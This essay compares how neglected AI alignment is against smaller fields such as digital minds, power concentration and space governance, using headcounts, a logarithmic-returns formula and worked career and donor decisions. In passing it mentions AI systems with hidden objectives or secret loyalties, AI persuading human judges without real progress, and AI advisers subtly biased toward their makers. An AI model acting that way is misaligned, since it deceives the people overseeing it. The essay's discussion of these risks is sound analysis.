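Taken at face value, the published figures imply that alignment has between 12 and 300 times as many people as a small field. Estimates for alignment run from 600 people to "a few thousand", say 3,000, and a small field might have 10 to 50. The low ratio is 600 divided by 50, and the high ratio is 3,000 divided by 10.

Birnbaum compares a few thousand people working full-time on AI safety with fewer than 50 on digital minds, a ratio of perhaps 60. But "a few thousand" fits the whole of AI safety, so the comparison is not like for like. The ratio for technical alignment alone is about 20.

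The ranges in the first table give these ratios of alignment to each of the other fields:

| Problem | People, central guess | People, lowest to highest | Money, central guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | 20 | 7–60 | 50 |
| Power concentration | 33 | 8–150 | 100 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 100 | 25–300 | 250 |
| Epistemic disruption | 17 | 4–60 | 50 |
| Space governance | 333 | 167–500 | Over 500 |

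The extreme ratios are unlikely, because both counts would have to be wrong, in opposite directions. For example, the ratio for digital minds is 7 only if as few as 500 people work on alignment and as many as 72 work on digital minds. If the two errors are independent, a range of roughly 10 to 44 deserves about as much confidence as the ranges for the two counts. The range would be narrower still if the errors are correlated, which they may be, since someone who counts part-timers generously in one field will probably do so in the other.

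The money column uses an assumed cost of $500 million a year for alignment, or $500,000 a person. The small fields cost less than half as much per person, partly because they need less computing power, so their gaps with alignment are larger in money than in people. The count of people is probably the better starting point for someone choosing a career, while a donor should probably start with the money.

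### From a ratio to marginal value

The ratios matter because they affect marginal value. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks this into three parts: how good it would be to solve the whole problem, what share of it a doubling of resources would solve, and how large an increase one more person represents. Under logarithmic returns, the parts combine into a short formula:

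**value of one more person ≈ S × p ÷ (R × ln 2)**

- S is the value of solving the whole problem.
- p is the share of the problem that each doubling of resources solves. When 80,000 Hours adopted this measure in 2017, it suggested 10–100% for a problem where progress is easy and 1% for one where progress is slow.
- R is the number of people already working on the problem.
- ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

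The formula follows from counting doublings. A field that grows from R₀ people to R doubles log₂(R ÷ R₀) times, so it achieves S × p × log₂(R ÷ R₀) during that growth. The value of one more person is the slope of this function at R.

Suppose that solving a problem is worth 1,000 units and each doubling of the number of people working on it solves 5% of it, or 50 units. If a field of 30 doubles, the 30 newcomers add 1.7 units each on average. The first adds about 2.4 and the last about 1.2, because the easier tasks are done first. In a field of 1,000 where the problem is worth the same and each doubling solves the same share, the next person adds only 0.07 units. The first newcomer to the small field adds about 33 times as much. This is the ratio of the field sizes, 1,000 to 30, because the problem's value and the share solved per doubling are the same in both fields and cancel out.

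So the smaller field is the better choice unless its S × p is more than 33 times lower. That could happen if its problem were six times less important and six times harder to make progress on.

80,000 Hours seems to give headcount less weight than the formula does. It ranks loss of control of AI and AI-enabled power concentration as nearly tied among the most pressing problems, even though far fewer people work on power concentration. Under the formula, one more person would do equal good on either problem only if S × p were around 33 times lower for power concentration, which is the other possible explanation for the ranking.

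On the 80,000 Hours scale for scoring problems, two points represent a factor of ten, so a 33-fold gap is only about three points. 80,000 Hours calls a difference of three or less a close call, and is reasonably confident only when the difference is at least four points, a factor of 100. The gap for power concentration reaches four points if the comparison uses money, and 80,000 Hours recommends using whichever measure shows the most resources.

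Personal fit can also offset much of the gap. The framework gives four points to someone exceptionally suited to a field and two to someone reasonably suited to it, which is a tenfold difference. For a researcher who is exceptionally suited to alignment but only reasonably suited to work on power concentration, the advantage of switching therefore falls from a factor of 33 to about 3.

For digital minds, the main doubt is about p. Birnbaum thinks this work is probably much harder to justify and carry out than alignment, but doesn't quantify the difference. If doubling the digital minds field would solve a twentieth as large a share of its problem as doubling the alignment field would, and the two problems matter equally, the advantage disappears.

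The importance of each problem depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. In MacAskill's example, the other problems would halve the value of any future without a takeover. If the probability of takeover is t, removing that risk gains 0.5 × t of the value of the best possible future, while solving all the other problems gains 0.5 × (1 − t). The five small fields in the table have a total of about 150 people, and alignment has about 6.7 times as many.

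With equal p, the next person should choose alignment only if t ÷ (1 − t) is greater than 6.7, which means a takeover risk above 87%. At MacAskill's illustrative 90%, alignment is narrowly the better choice. At 50%, one more person does 6.7 times as much good on the other problems as on alignment. But if those problems would reduce the future's value by only a tenth instead of half, the break-even risk falls to 43%. MacAskill didn't make this calculation, and it assumes that alignment is the only way to prevent takeover. Still, it shows that people who agree on every headcount can reasonably disagree about where to work.

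### Whether returns are logarithmic

80,000 Hours thinks that returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically. One argument for this is that tasks vary widely in difficulty. Suppose that a field has ten tasks that take one person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. If people do the easiest tasks first, the first ten take 10 person-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each set of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before, so returns diminish roughly logarithmically if easy and hard tasks are equally valuable.

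Returns could fall more slowly. If marginal value is proportional to R^−0.5, total progress grows with the square root of R. The table shows how this and other assumptions change the advantage of a field of 30 over one of 1,000 when both follow the same curve.

| How marginal value changes with R | Advantage of the smaller field |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1 |
| Falls as R to the power −0.5 | 6 |
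| Falls as R to the power −1 (logarithmic returns) | 33 |
| Falls as R to the power −1.5 | 192 |

These differences arise because the curves imply different things about p. With square-root returns, doubling the larger field solves almost six times as much as doubling the smaller one, so p differs between the two fields. Someone who estimates p separately for each field at its present size can still use the formula, and will be wrong by only about 20% even if returns follow a square root. It is riskier to assume that p is the same in a field of 30 as in a field of 1,000.

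Alignment may also be a problem where partial progress is worth little. If a method controls an AI system in all but one dangerous situation, that situation could be enough for a takeover. The last year of research would then be worth as much as the first, and the number of people already in the field would not be a reason to work on something else.

But nobody knows how much work a solution needs. If someone thinks it is as likely to take between 10,000 and 20,000 person-years as between 20,000 and 40,000, then each doubling of the total work done adds the same chance of success, and the expected returns are logarithmic. This is a fairly good defence of applying the formula to alignment, though it depends on being that uncertain.

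### When a field is too small

In a very small field, marginal value can rise as more people join. Simcikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, gives the example of rodents fed to pet snakes. Simcikas used to think it was an advantage that apparently nobody worked on this, but later saw a disadvantage too. The first people have to do set-up work, such as learning the subject from scratch, before they achieve anything.

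Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues more generally that curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape, so we can't simply infer the value of the next dollar from the resources already invested. A reply to *A cause can be too neglected* quotes Oesterheld's view that many interventions have increasing returns at first, for instance because people learn and specialise.

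Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group auditing AI systems for secret loyalties achieves nothing until it has ten people, and then achieves 33 times as much per person as the next alignment researcher would. If nobody follows the first recruit, that person would have done more good in alignment. If there is a 10% chance that nine others follow, the first recruit's expected share of the group's output is 3.3 times what the next alignment researcher would add. If the chance is below 3%, the recruit would do more good in alignment.

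A funder who can pay for all ten people at once doesn't face this problem. One reader of Simcikas's post suggested measuring neglectedness against the size of the planned investment, since set-up costs might use up a small sum but not a large one. A field can therefore be a poor choice for one volunteer but a good one for a foundation.

This objection is strongest for space governance, which has three FTE, and weaker for digital minds and power concentration, which already have several working groups. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas. Simcikas calls set-up costs only a minor argument against entering a new field, because the first people to work on a problem may discover that it is more promising than expected.

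### Adding adjacent work

Counting adjacent work narrows the gap with alignment most for space governance. Space governance has only three focused FTE, and alignment has about 330 times as many people. If 450 people doing adjacent work each count as a tenth of a focused worker, the effective total for space governance is 48 and the ratio falls to 21.

80,000 Hours dropped accidental contributions from its measure of neglectedness in 2017 because including them had proved impractical. It relies on its measure of solvability to correct for the omission. If people who aren't focused on a problem do most of the useful work on it, doubling the few who are won't solve much more of it.

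In space governance, three more focused people would raise the effective total from 48 to 51. Under logarithmic returns, that would achieve about 9% as much as doubling the total. Applying this lower solvability to the three focused FTE reduces the ratio from 333 to about 29, which is close enough to 21 given how rough the inputs are. It would be a mistake to combine the narrow count of three with the progress expected from doubling the whole field.

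The alignment count should also include adjacent work. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people research frontier AI, and some of them make models more reliable or easier to understand without calling it alignment. If 10,000 people each counted as a twentieth of an alignment researcher, they would add 500. The last column of the table uses this invented weight. The adjacent totals for the small fields come from each field's worked example, and some of those inputs are also invented.

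| Problem | Focused work only | Adjacent work in the small field only | Adjacent work on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| Power concentration | 33 | 22 | 33 |
| Epistemic disruption | 17 | 8 | 13 |
| Space governance | 333 | 21 | 31 |

For digital minds and power concentration, the two adjustments cancel out. For space governance they don't come close to cancelling out, because adjacent work makes up nearly all of its effective total. A claim that space governance is hundreds of times more neglected than alignment depends on counting the work of ordinary space lawyers as almost nothing. 80,000 Hours guards against such claims more crudely, by assuming that any problem receives at least $1 million a year unless it has searched thoroughly. Its scoring table treats that sum as equivalent to about ten people, so this assumption alone would reduce the ratio from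 333 to 100.

The boundaries of S have to match those of R. If S includes all the damage that AI could do to public knowledge, then R should include everyone who reduces that damage, not only the 60 people whose work fits a narrow definition. For example, a fundraiser could make safety in reinforcement learning look neglected by pointing out that McAleese's list has only 29 FTE on it, about as many as work on power concentration, but solving it would settle only part of alignment. Dividing alignment into 30 equal parts, each with a thirtieth of the people and the value, wouldn't change how much good the next person would do.

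S should also cover only what people today can affect. People who argue for space governance often count the value of billions of galaxies, but a researcher in 2026 may have no way to influence how anyone settles most of them. If the researcher can affect only 1% of that value, the advantage of 333 falls to about 3.

### Objections to using neglectedness at all

Some critics in the effective altruism movement think that neglectedness gets far too much weight. They argue that people learn more about where they can help from even a brief study of a problem than from the number of people already working on it. For example, a newcomer who spent two weeks finding out whether auditors can detect a hidden loyalty would learn whether there is useful work to do, which they couldn't learn from a headcount of 30.

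The critics also object that the framework adds no information by splitting the good done per extra person into three parts, because multiplying the parts together cancels the intermediate terms and gives back the same quantity. And a count of people doesn't show how steeply returns fall. A very large problem may still have plenty of easy tasks left after a thousand people have joined, while a small one may run out after ten.

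The best reply is that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Nobody can directly measure how much good the next researcher on gradual disempowerment will do. 80,000 Hours uses its framework for such cases because cost-effectiveness is extremely hard to estimate for original research and political advocacy. We can at least count R, and p captures the slope of returns if people estimate p separately for each field. The headcount is then one of three inputs, and someone who has studied the problem should use what they learned to estimate the other two.

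This reply works for the full framework, but people often give "only 30 people work on this" as their whole argument, without stating S or p. The critics are right that the headcount alone isn't enough.

A count may also be low because well-informed funders have looked at the problem and decided that nothing can be done. In that case, the low count is a warning. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, a huge problem that is neglected partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. Neglect is a good sign only when people have bad reasons for it, such as not caring about those who would benefit.

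Digital minds may be neglected for both kinds of reason. AI systems can't vote or pay for research, so even a serious problem could go unnoticed. But researchers don't know how to tell what an AI system feels, which is a good reason to work on something else. Power concentration is different, because almost everyone has an interest in preventing a coup. Its low count is probably due more to the subject being new. Few people have had time to examine AI-enabled coups and reject the topic, so the small number of researchers is weak evidence of whether the work is worth doing.

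### This year's people, past work or future work

So far R has meant the people working this year. That makes sense for tasks that somebody has to repeat, such as monitoring how governments use AI. But nobody needs to find a 2020 research result again in 2026, so for research, R should arguably be all the person-years that people have put into the problem.

The newer fields look even more neglected if we count all the work done so far instead of just this year's workforce. If alignment has always grown by 21% a year, as McAleese's fitted curve suggests for technical safety, a workforce of 1,000 today implies about 5,800 person-years of work so far. If power concentration has doubled every year to reach 30 people, it has had about 60 person-years. Alignment has then had almost 100 times as much work, which is about three times the ratio between the two fields' current workforces.

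Future work can reverse this. If AGI arrives at the end of 2031, a researcher deciding what to do now should consider how much work each field will have received by then. Someone who joins a small field that is about to grow quickly may only do work that a later recruit would have done slightly later. The next table adds five years of projected work to each field's past work. Alignment grows by 21% a year throughout and reaches a total of about 15,000 person-years.

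| Yearly growth in power concentration | People in 2031 | Person-years by the end of 2031 | Ratio of alignment to power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 78 | 450 | 33 |
| 50% | 230 | 680 | 22 |
| 100% | 960 | 1,920 | 8 |

Each row assumes that the field grew at the same rate in the past. The ratio falls from 33 to 8 even though each field's current headcount is the same in every row. Doubling every year for five years would be extraordinary, but a single large grant round can double a field of 30 people, and funders have only recently started paying for this work.

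Alignment could speed up too. Philanthropic funding for AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, and much of that money hasn't led to hiring yet. If alignment grew by 50% a year and power concentration by only 21%, the ratio would rise to about 50.

The comparison also depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives at the end of 2028 and the number of people working on power concentration doubles every year until then, they will have done about 240 person-years of work, against 8,400 for alignment. The ratio is 35 because the smaller field has had too little time to catch up. People who expect AGI soon can therefore rely more on today's headcounts than people who expect it later.

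80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for future effort and suggests considering where resources are heading. For the small fields, this means asking funders about their plans, which could change the answer more than a better count of current staff would. It also means asking whether later work can replace work done now. A theory of AI consciousness might be just as useful in 2035, but a safeguard against a coup has to be in place before the coup happens.

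Birnbaum makes a similar point in favour of alignment. Some people think that the risk of extinction is highest now and will fall later, which would leave future AI safety researchers with little to do. If they're right, future workers can't make up for a shortage today, and alignment is more neglected than you would think from its 1,000 people. Birnbaum finds it much less clear that work on digital minds is as urgent. If most work on digital minds can wait and most work on alignment can't, part of the 20-fold gap between them is justified.

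## Checking whether a small field can use more people and money

Some of the gap between alignment and the smaller fields may persist because the smaller fields can't yet use many newcomers. The marginal value formula assumes that the next person finds useful work. Suppose a field of 30 has four people experienced enough to supervise others, and each can take on two newcomers a year. If 40 people join in one year, 32 of them have nobody to tell them which questions matter or whether their work is good. If those 32 achieve nothing, the average newcomer is worth a fifth of what the formula predicts, and the small field's 33-fold advantage over alignment falls to about 7.

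Vacancies and rejections are better evidence than headcount of whether a small field can use more people and money. We can't tell from a headcount of 30 whether there are good projects for more people to work on. If a post stays empty although the salary is available, suitable people are scarce. If an organisation turns good applicants away because it can't pay them, money is scarce. If it has money and good applicants and still can't hire, it is probably short of managers.

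MacAskill compares the new areas to AI takeover and biorisk in about 2014. He expects most interested people to follow other careers for now, while a few build the missing organisations. He would like at least half of the effective altruism movement to be thinking about switching to these areas later.

Funders can speed this up. According to Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, MATS started as a students' side project, with a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each. Hazell used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, which funded MATS. He chose the example as a success, so most small training grants probably achieve much less.

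### Training and pay

Alignment has far more training places than the smaller fields, and still turns most applicants away. Kairos, which trains people for AI safety, received 6,000 applications for the latest round of its research programme SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 (Kairos, 2026). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reports that many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

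*Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship (Aug 3–9, Cambridge University)* advertised 15 places on a one-week course about digital minds. That is one place for every three people working in the field, though the digital minds places at MATS, Neuromatch and elsewhere raise the ratio somewhat. By comparison, at least 2,000 people finish AI safety fellowships this year, about two for every person already working on alignment.

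If an alignment programme has 12 applicants for each place, a person who declines a place usually makes room for someone almost as good, so the field loses only the difference between the two. In a small field with no spare applicants, the work that person would have done may not happen at all.

Pay also draws people toward alignment. Some employers offer technical safety researchers $1 million packages, 7 to 18 times what Longview Philanthropy pays its research fellows on digital minds. But this gap is mostly between companies and non-profits. Kairos, for example, offers its generalists $105,000 to $145,000 outside the most expensive cities, and Longview's top rate is $150,000. Someone who turns down an AI company to work on digital minds may therefore give up most of their income, but the difference may be small for someone choosing between two non-profits.

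### Mentors, early mistakes and lost alignment work

One reader of MacAskill's proposal agreed that the new areas matter about as much as AI safety, but didn't want ordinary newcomers to enter them yet. Mentors are scarcer there, and it takes longer to find out whether work was good. Early researchers could also do harm by setting a bad direction for a young field. For example, if the first researchers on AI welfare settled on a poor test for distress, companies might train their models to pass it, making real distress harder for later researchers to detect.

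A mistake in work on power concentration could help the wrong people. For example, a detailed public account of how to seize power with AI might give someone the idea. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers work that a would-be dictator can't easily use, such as audits and transparency rules. It advises people to work on something else if they lack good judgement on such matters and have nobody whose judgement they can rely on.

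Another reader worried that a sudden influx of recruits who think alike could distort the subject, even if each of them were reasonable. Effective altruists tend to reason about the welfare of individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment is partly about how institutions and cultures change.

The first critic also pointed out that people who can work alone on confusing questions are valuable in AI safety. Zurek's review supports this. AI safety has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, so employers look for recruits who need little supervision. A small field without mentors needs such people too.

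That is a good reason to be careful about moving experienced alignment researchers. It applies much less to people who were never likely to work on technical alignment. Longview Philanthropy's call on power concentration, for instance, invited former military officers, economists, legislative staff and investigative journalists. Having a former officer design rules for the command of autonomous weapons takes almost nothing away from alignment research.

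Even a newcomer who finds a mentor may not work on the neglected part of a field. In the comments on Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that broad recruitment into digital minds would mostly produce people who study whether present AI systems are conscious, with little effect on the long-run future. Longview's programme officer replied that a funder can choose between, say, machine learning and law, but has little control over which questions the new specialists pursue.

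The officer's rough breakdown of recent funding partly supports the objection. About half went to building the field and 40% to research. A tenth of the field-building money and a quarter of the research money, or 15% of the total, concerned the role of AI minds in society. Doubling the headcount without changing these shares would leave most of the gap in law and policy. The officer did expect later rounds to focus more on law.

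### Problems that may need a long pause

A more pessimistic reader thought that some of these problems can't be reduced to an acceptable level without pausing AI development, perhaps for decades. Protecting digital minds may require a good understanding of consciousness. Resisting AI persuasion may require a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning sound. Power may concentrate after AGI whatever anyone does. The reader also feared that a new movement would create people whose income and status depended on having solutions, making them reluctant to admit that only a pause would help.

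MacAskill, who himself favours slowing down, answered that the aim is to do as much expected good as possible, which doesn't require solving a problem completely. He also thinks extra time has diminishing returns. If its value rises logarithmically, stretching the period of fastest AI progress from six months to a year helps as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier.

The critic replied that returns may not diminish if a good future depends on solving several problems at once. In the critic's formula, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). The last column below assumes that four such problems are independent.

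| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% |

The second decade helps half as much as the first for a single problem, but slightly more for all four together, where the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 27.

We can use the same numbers to value research, which neither of them did. Suppose that, without a pause, more researchers raise the chance of solving one problem from 50% to 60%. If each problem matters separately, the gain is 10 percentage points on that problem. If the future is worthless unless people solve all four, the chance of success rises only from 6.25% to 7.5%.

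MacAskill's answer is convincing for power concentration, because a law that closes one route to a coup is useful even if other routes stay open. It is less convincing for problems where partial success is worth little. The warning about people with a stake in their own solutions applies to both kinds of problem. Funders could respond by paying some researchers to find out which problems can't be solved in time. Their findings would also help advocates of a pause.

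### Whether people or money is scarcer

In AI safety as a whole, several funders say they have more money than their staff can give away. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Dividing this year's forecast total among them gives $31–62 million per person. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw it turn down or delay proposals that seemed good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them.

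Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, made the same case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog 2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that other major funders are short of staff too. All three sources have some interest in the claim, since Muehlhauser was recruiting, Hazell was moving to another funder, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

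Readers disputed Muehlhauser's post. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund them. Marcus Abramovitch divided the roughly 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which didn't sound to him like a shortage of grantmakers.

Muehlhauser replied that some groups with funding gaps want money from other sources, and that others could put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Its staff also spend much of their time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than assessing an application. The shortage therefore seems real, but it depends partly on how active and selective a funder is, since a less demanding one could spend the money faster.

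Founders and managers are also scarce. Kairos says that AI safety now needs generalists, who can run programmes and start projects, more than it needs researchers. Zurek heard that vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos had three staff in January, now has 12 and aims for 18 by the end of the year. One reader warned that it was trying to do too much at once.

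The evidence on digital minds is mixed. Longview Philanthropy calls talent its "top bottleneck", but in the same appeal it asked for $2.5 million for projects that were ready to start. At $100,000 to $250,000 a person, that would pay for 10 to 25 people for a year, a large addition to a field of about 50. So in 2025 a lack of money was holding back people who were already available, even if the field also needed more specialists in the long run. Longview's second round of awards could show whether that is still true.

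Work on power concentration seems to be short of people who can turn a vague problem into a project. 80,000 Hours says that few jobs exist and that it can't yet recommend any approach to large numbers of people. Forethought looked for people who could make progress on poorly defined questions, and offered them expert advice and help with administration as well as money. But Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported impressive applicants for its research posts. Forethought expected to hire at least three, and possibly more with enough funding. These posts cover all of its topics, so they are only indirect evidence about power concentration.

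Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that people will apply once someone offers them a way in. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 fellowships on how AI systems can cooperate, 35% more than the year before. With about 17 applicants per place, the field isn't short of interest, though many of the applicants may be unsuitable.

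| Field | Sign that people are scarce | Sign that money is scarce | Probably scarcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Too few mentors and managers | Some groups say they could use more | Experienced people |
| Digital minds | Few trained specialists | $2.5 million of projects lacked funds in 2025 | Both |
| Power concentration | Few people able to start projects | One group could hire more with more money | Founders and managers |
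| Gradual disempowerment | Only a handful of groups | None public | Unclear |
| Epistemic disruption | Few projects build the tools | The US government cancelled research grants | Money for research; unclear for tools |
| Space governance | A new organisation is looking for staff | 10–15 people do the work of three | Possibly money |

The last column is a judgement based on little evidence. For space governance, it assumes that some of the people now working part time would do more if someone paid them. If all of them went full time, the field would grow from three FTE to between 10 and 15 without recruiting anyone. Several may prefer their other work, but a funder could ask them. The cancelled misinformation grants probably also left trained researchers looking for funding.

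In a small field, one grantmaker's time can matter as much as the size of the fund. The digital minds field costs about $10 million a year, a fraction of what an average AI safety grantmaker handles. If the one grantmaker who knows the subject spends a few months on something else, most of the field's new projects may have to wait.

### Paying for AI labour

Money could partly replace people as AI systems do more of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers work on making AI more capable as well as on alignment, and people still need to check the projects Claude leads.

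Suppose, for illustration, that AI did 26% of all alignment research. The field's 1,000 people would do the other 74%, so the total would equal the work of about 1,350 people without AI. If a field of 30 people got no help from AI, alignment would get 45 times as much work done as that field, up from 33 times. The ratio would stay at 33 if AI helped both fields equally.

The effect on the value of the next alignment researcher depends on who directs the AI. If each researcher brings a share of the AI labour with them, the newcomer adds the work of 1.35 people to a field of 1,350, and the formula gives the same value as before. If AI labour depends only on how much computing power funders buy, the newcomer adds one person's work to 1,350, and their value falls by 26%, which would make money more valuable relative to people than before.

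AI labour probably helps most where a computer can check the result. For example, researchers can hide an objective in a model, have AI agents build tools to find it, and count how often the agents succeed. This helps alignment, but also work on secret loyalties, which is part of the power concentration problem. A small field can benefit from AI labour if it has tasks like this.

Conceptual questions are harder to delegate to AI systems. Nobody can check a claim that a model is conscious against a known answer, so people have to judge the argument for it. The critic who favoured a pause warned that AI systems may find it easier to persuade human judges than to make real progress. Some alignment questions are hard to delegate for the same reason, such as whether a model that behaves well in every test would still do so if it had real power.

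Political work depends on people for other reasons. An AI system can draft a bill and list the objections to it, but a legislator may want to hear from a retired general or a constituent. AI advisers could also, as 80,000 Hours warns, be subtly biased in favour of the companies that built them. That would be a serious fault in research on whether those companies have too much power or have obligations to their models.

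MacAskill expects it to become much easier to exchange money for labour as AI approaches AGI, because an organisation could add AI staff without a hiring round. So far, organisations differ on using AI even for routine administration. Zurek found that people who run fellowships are sceptical of letting AI judge applications, except perhaps to remove obvious mismatches, whereas Kairos says it has had to automate much of its screening because it receives so many applications. If AI takes on more of the work, headcounts will become a less accurate measure of how much work a field gets, and computing budgets will need to be counted too.

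### A researcher's decision

A researcher with an offer from an alignment group might consider working on power concentration instead. The formula gives power concentration a 33-fold advantage if the two problems are equally important and tractable. The table adjusts this figure for two such researchers, each with a one in five chance of finding useful work on power concentration. The first is equally suited to both fields, and the next applicant for the alignment post would be 80% as good. The second is ten times better at alignment than at power concentration, and the next applicant would be a tenth as good.

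| Step | Equally suited to both | Exceptional at alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage from headcounts | 33 | 33 |
| After a one in five chance of useful work | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| After personal fit | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| After allowing for the replacement in alignment | 33 | 0.73 |

The first person should switch and the second should stay. All the inputs except the headcounts are invented, but the order of the two results is fairly robust. If one newcomer in ten does as much damage as a successful one does good, both final figures fall by half. The first person's advantage falls back to 6.6 if the new job is one of a few advertised posts with an equally good runner-up, because the runner-up would have done that work too.

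Before deciding, the researcher should find out:

- who would supervise the work, and for how many hours a month
- what they could finish in three months, and who could tell whether it was any good
- who would get the alignment post if they turned it down
- whether experts think the project could backfire
- whether an alignment group would take them back after a year

A short trial, such as the three months that Longview's career funding typically covers, would answer several of these questions. Waiting three or four years for the field to mature, as the critic of MacAskill's proposal suggested, is sensible for someone who expects AGI in 2035, but someone who expects it in 2029 would miss most of the period in which the work could matter.

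### A donor's decision

A donor with $200,000 for digital minds could pay one researcher for about a year. The same sum would cover less than half a year of an alignment researcher's work at $500,000 a year. The donor could instead fund training, with perhaps $125,000 for half a year of a senior researcher's time and $75,000 for five three-month stipends of $15,000 each.

If one of the five fellows stays in the field for three years because of the training, the donor gains three years of work and loses half a year of the mentor's research. The net gain is 2.5 years, compared with one year from hiring a researcher directly. The two options break even if each fellow has a 10% chance of staying for three years because of the training. But training is a poor choice if nobody will pay the fellow's later salary.

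The donor should also ask what other funders would do. If Longview would have paid for the same project anyway, the gift frees Longview's money for its next choice. The gift then does as much good as that next project, which could be nearly as good as the first or much worse.

The answers the donor needs are mostly about particular people and projects:

- whether a named person is ready to start, and what they will do without the grant
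- which funders have already said no, and whether they lacked time or disliked the project
- who will manage the work
- who will pay when the grant ends
- whether large funders are unable to support it for legal or political reasons

A project refused for lack of time is still an opportunity for other funders, but a refusal on the merits is a reason for caution. The last question matters because a call can exclude some kinds of project. Longview's call on power concentration, for example, excluded partisan projects and attempts to influence elections.

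Donors with less money have fewer ways to delegate these questions. Longview Philanthropy has closed its public fund, the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, to new donations, and offers its private funds mainly to people who give more than $100,000. A donor with $5,000 can still ask a small organisation what it would do with the money, but a few hours spent checking may be worth more than the gift.
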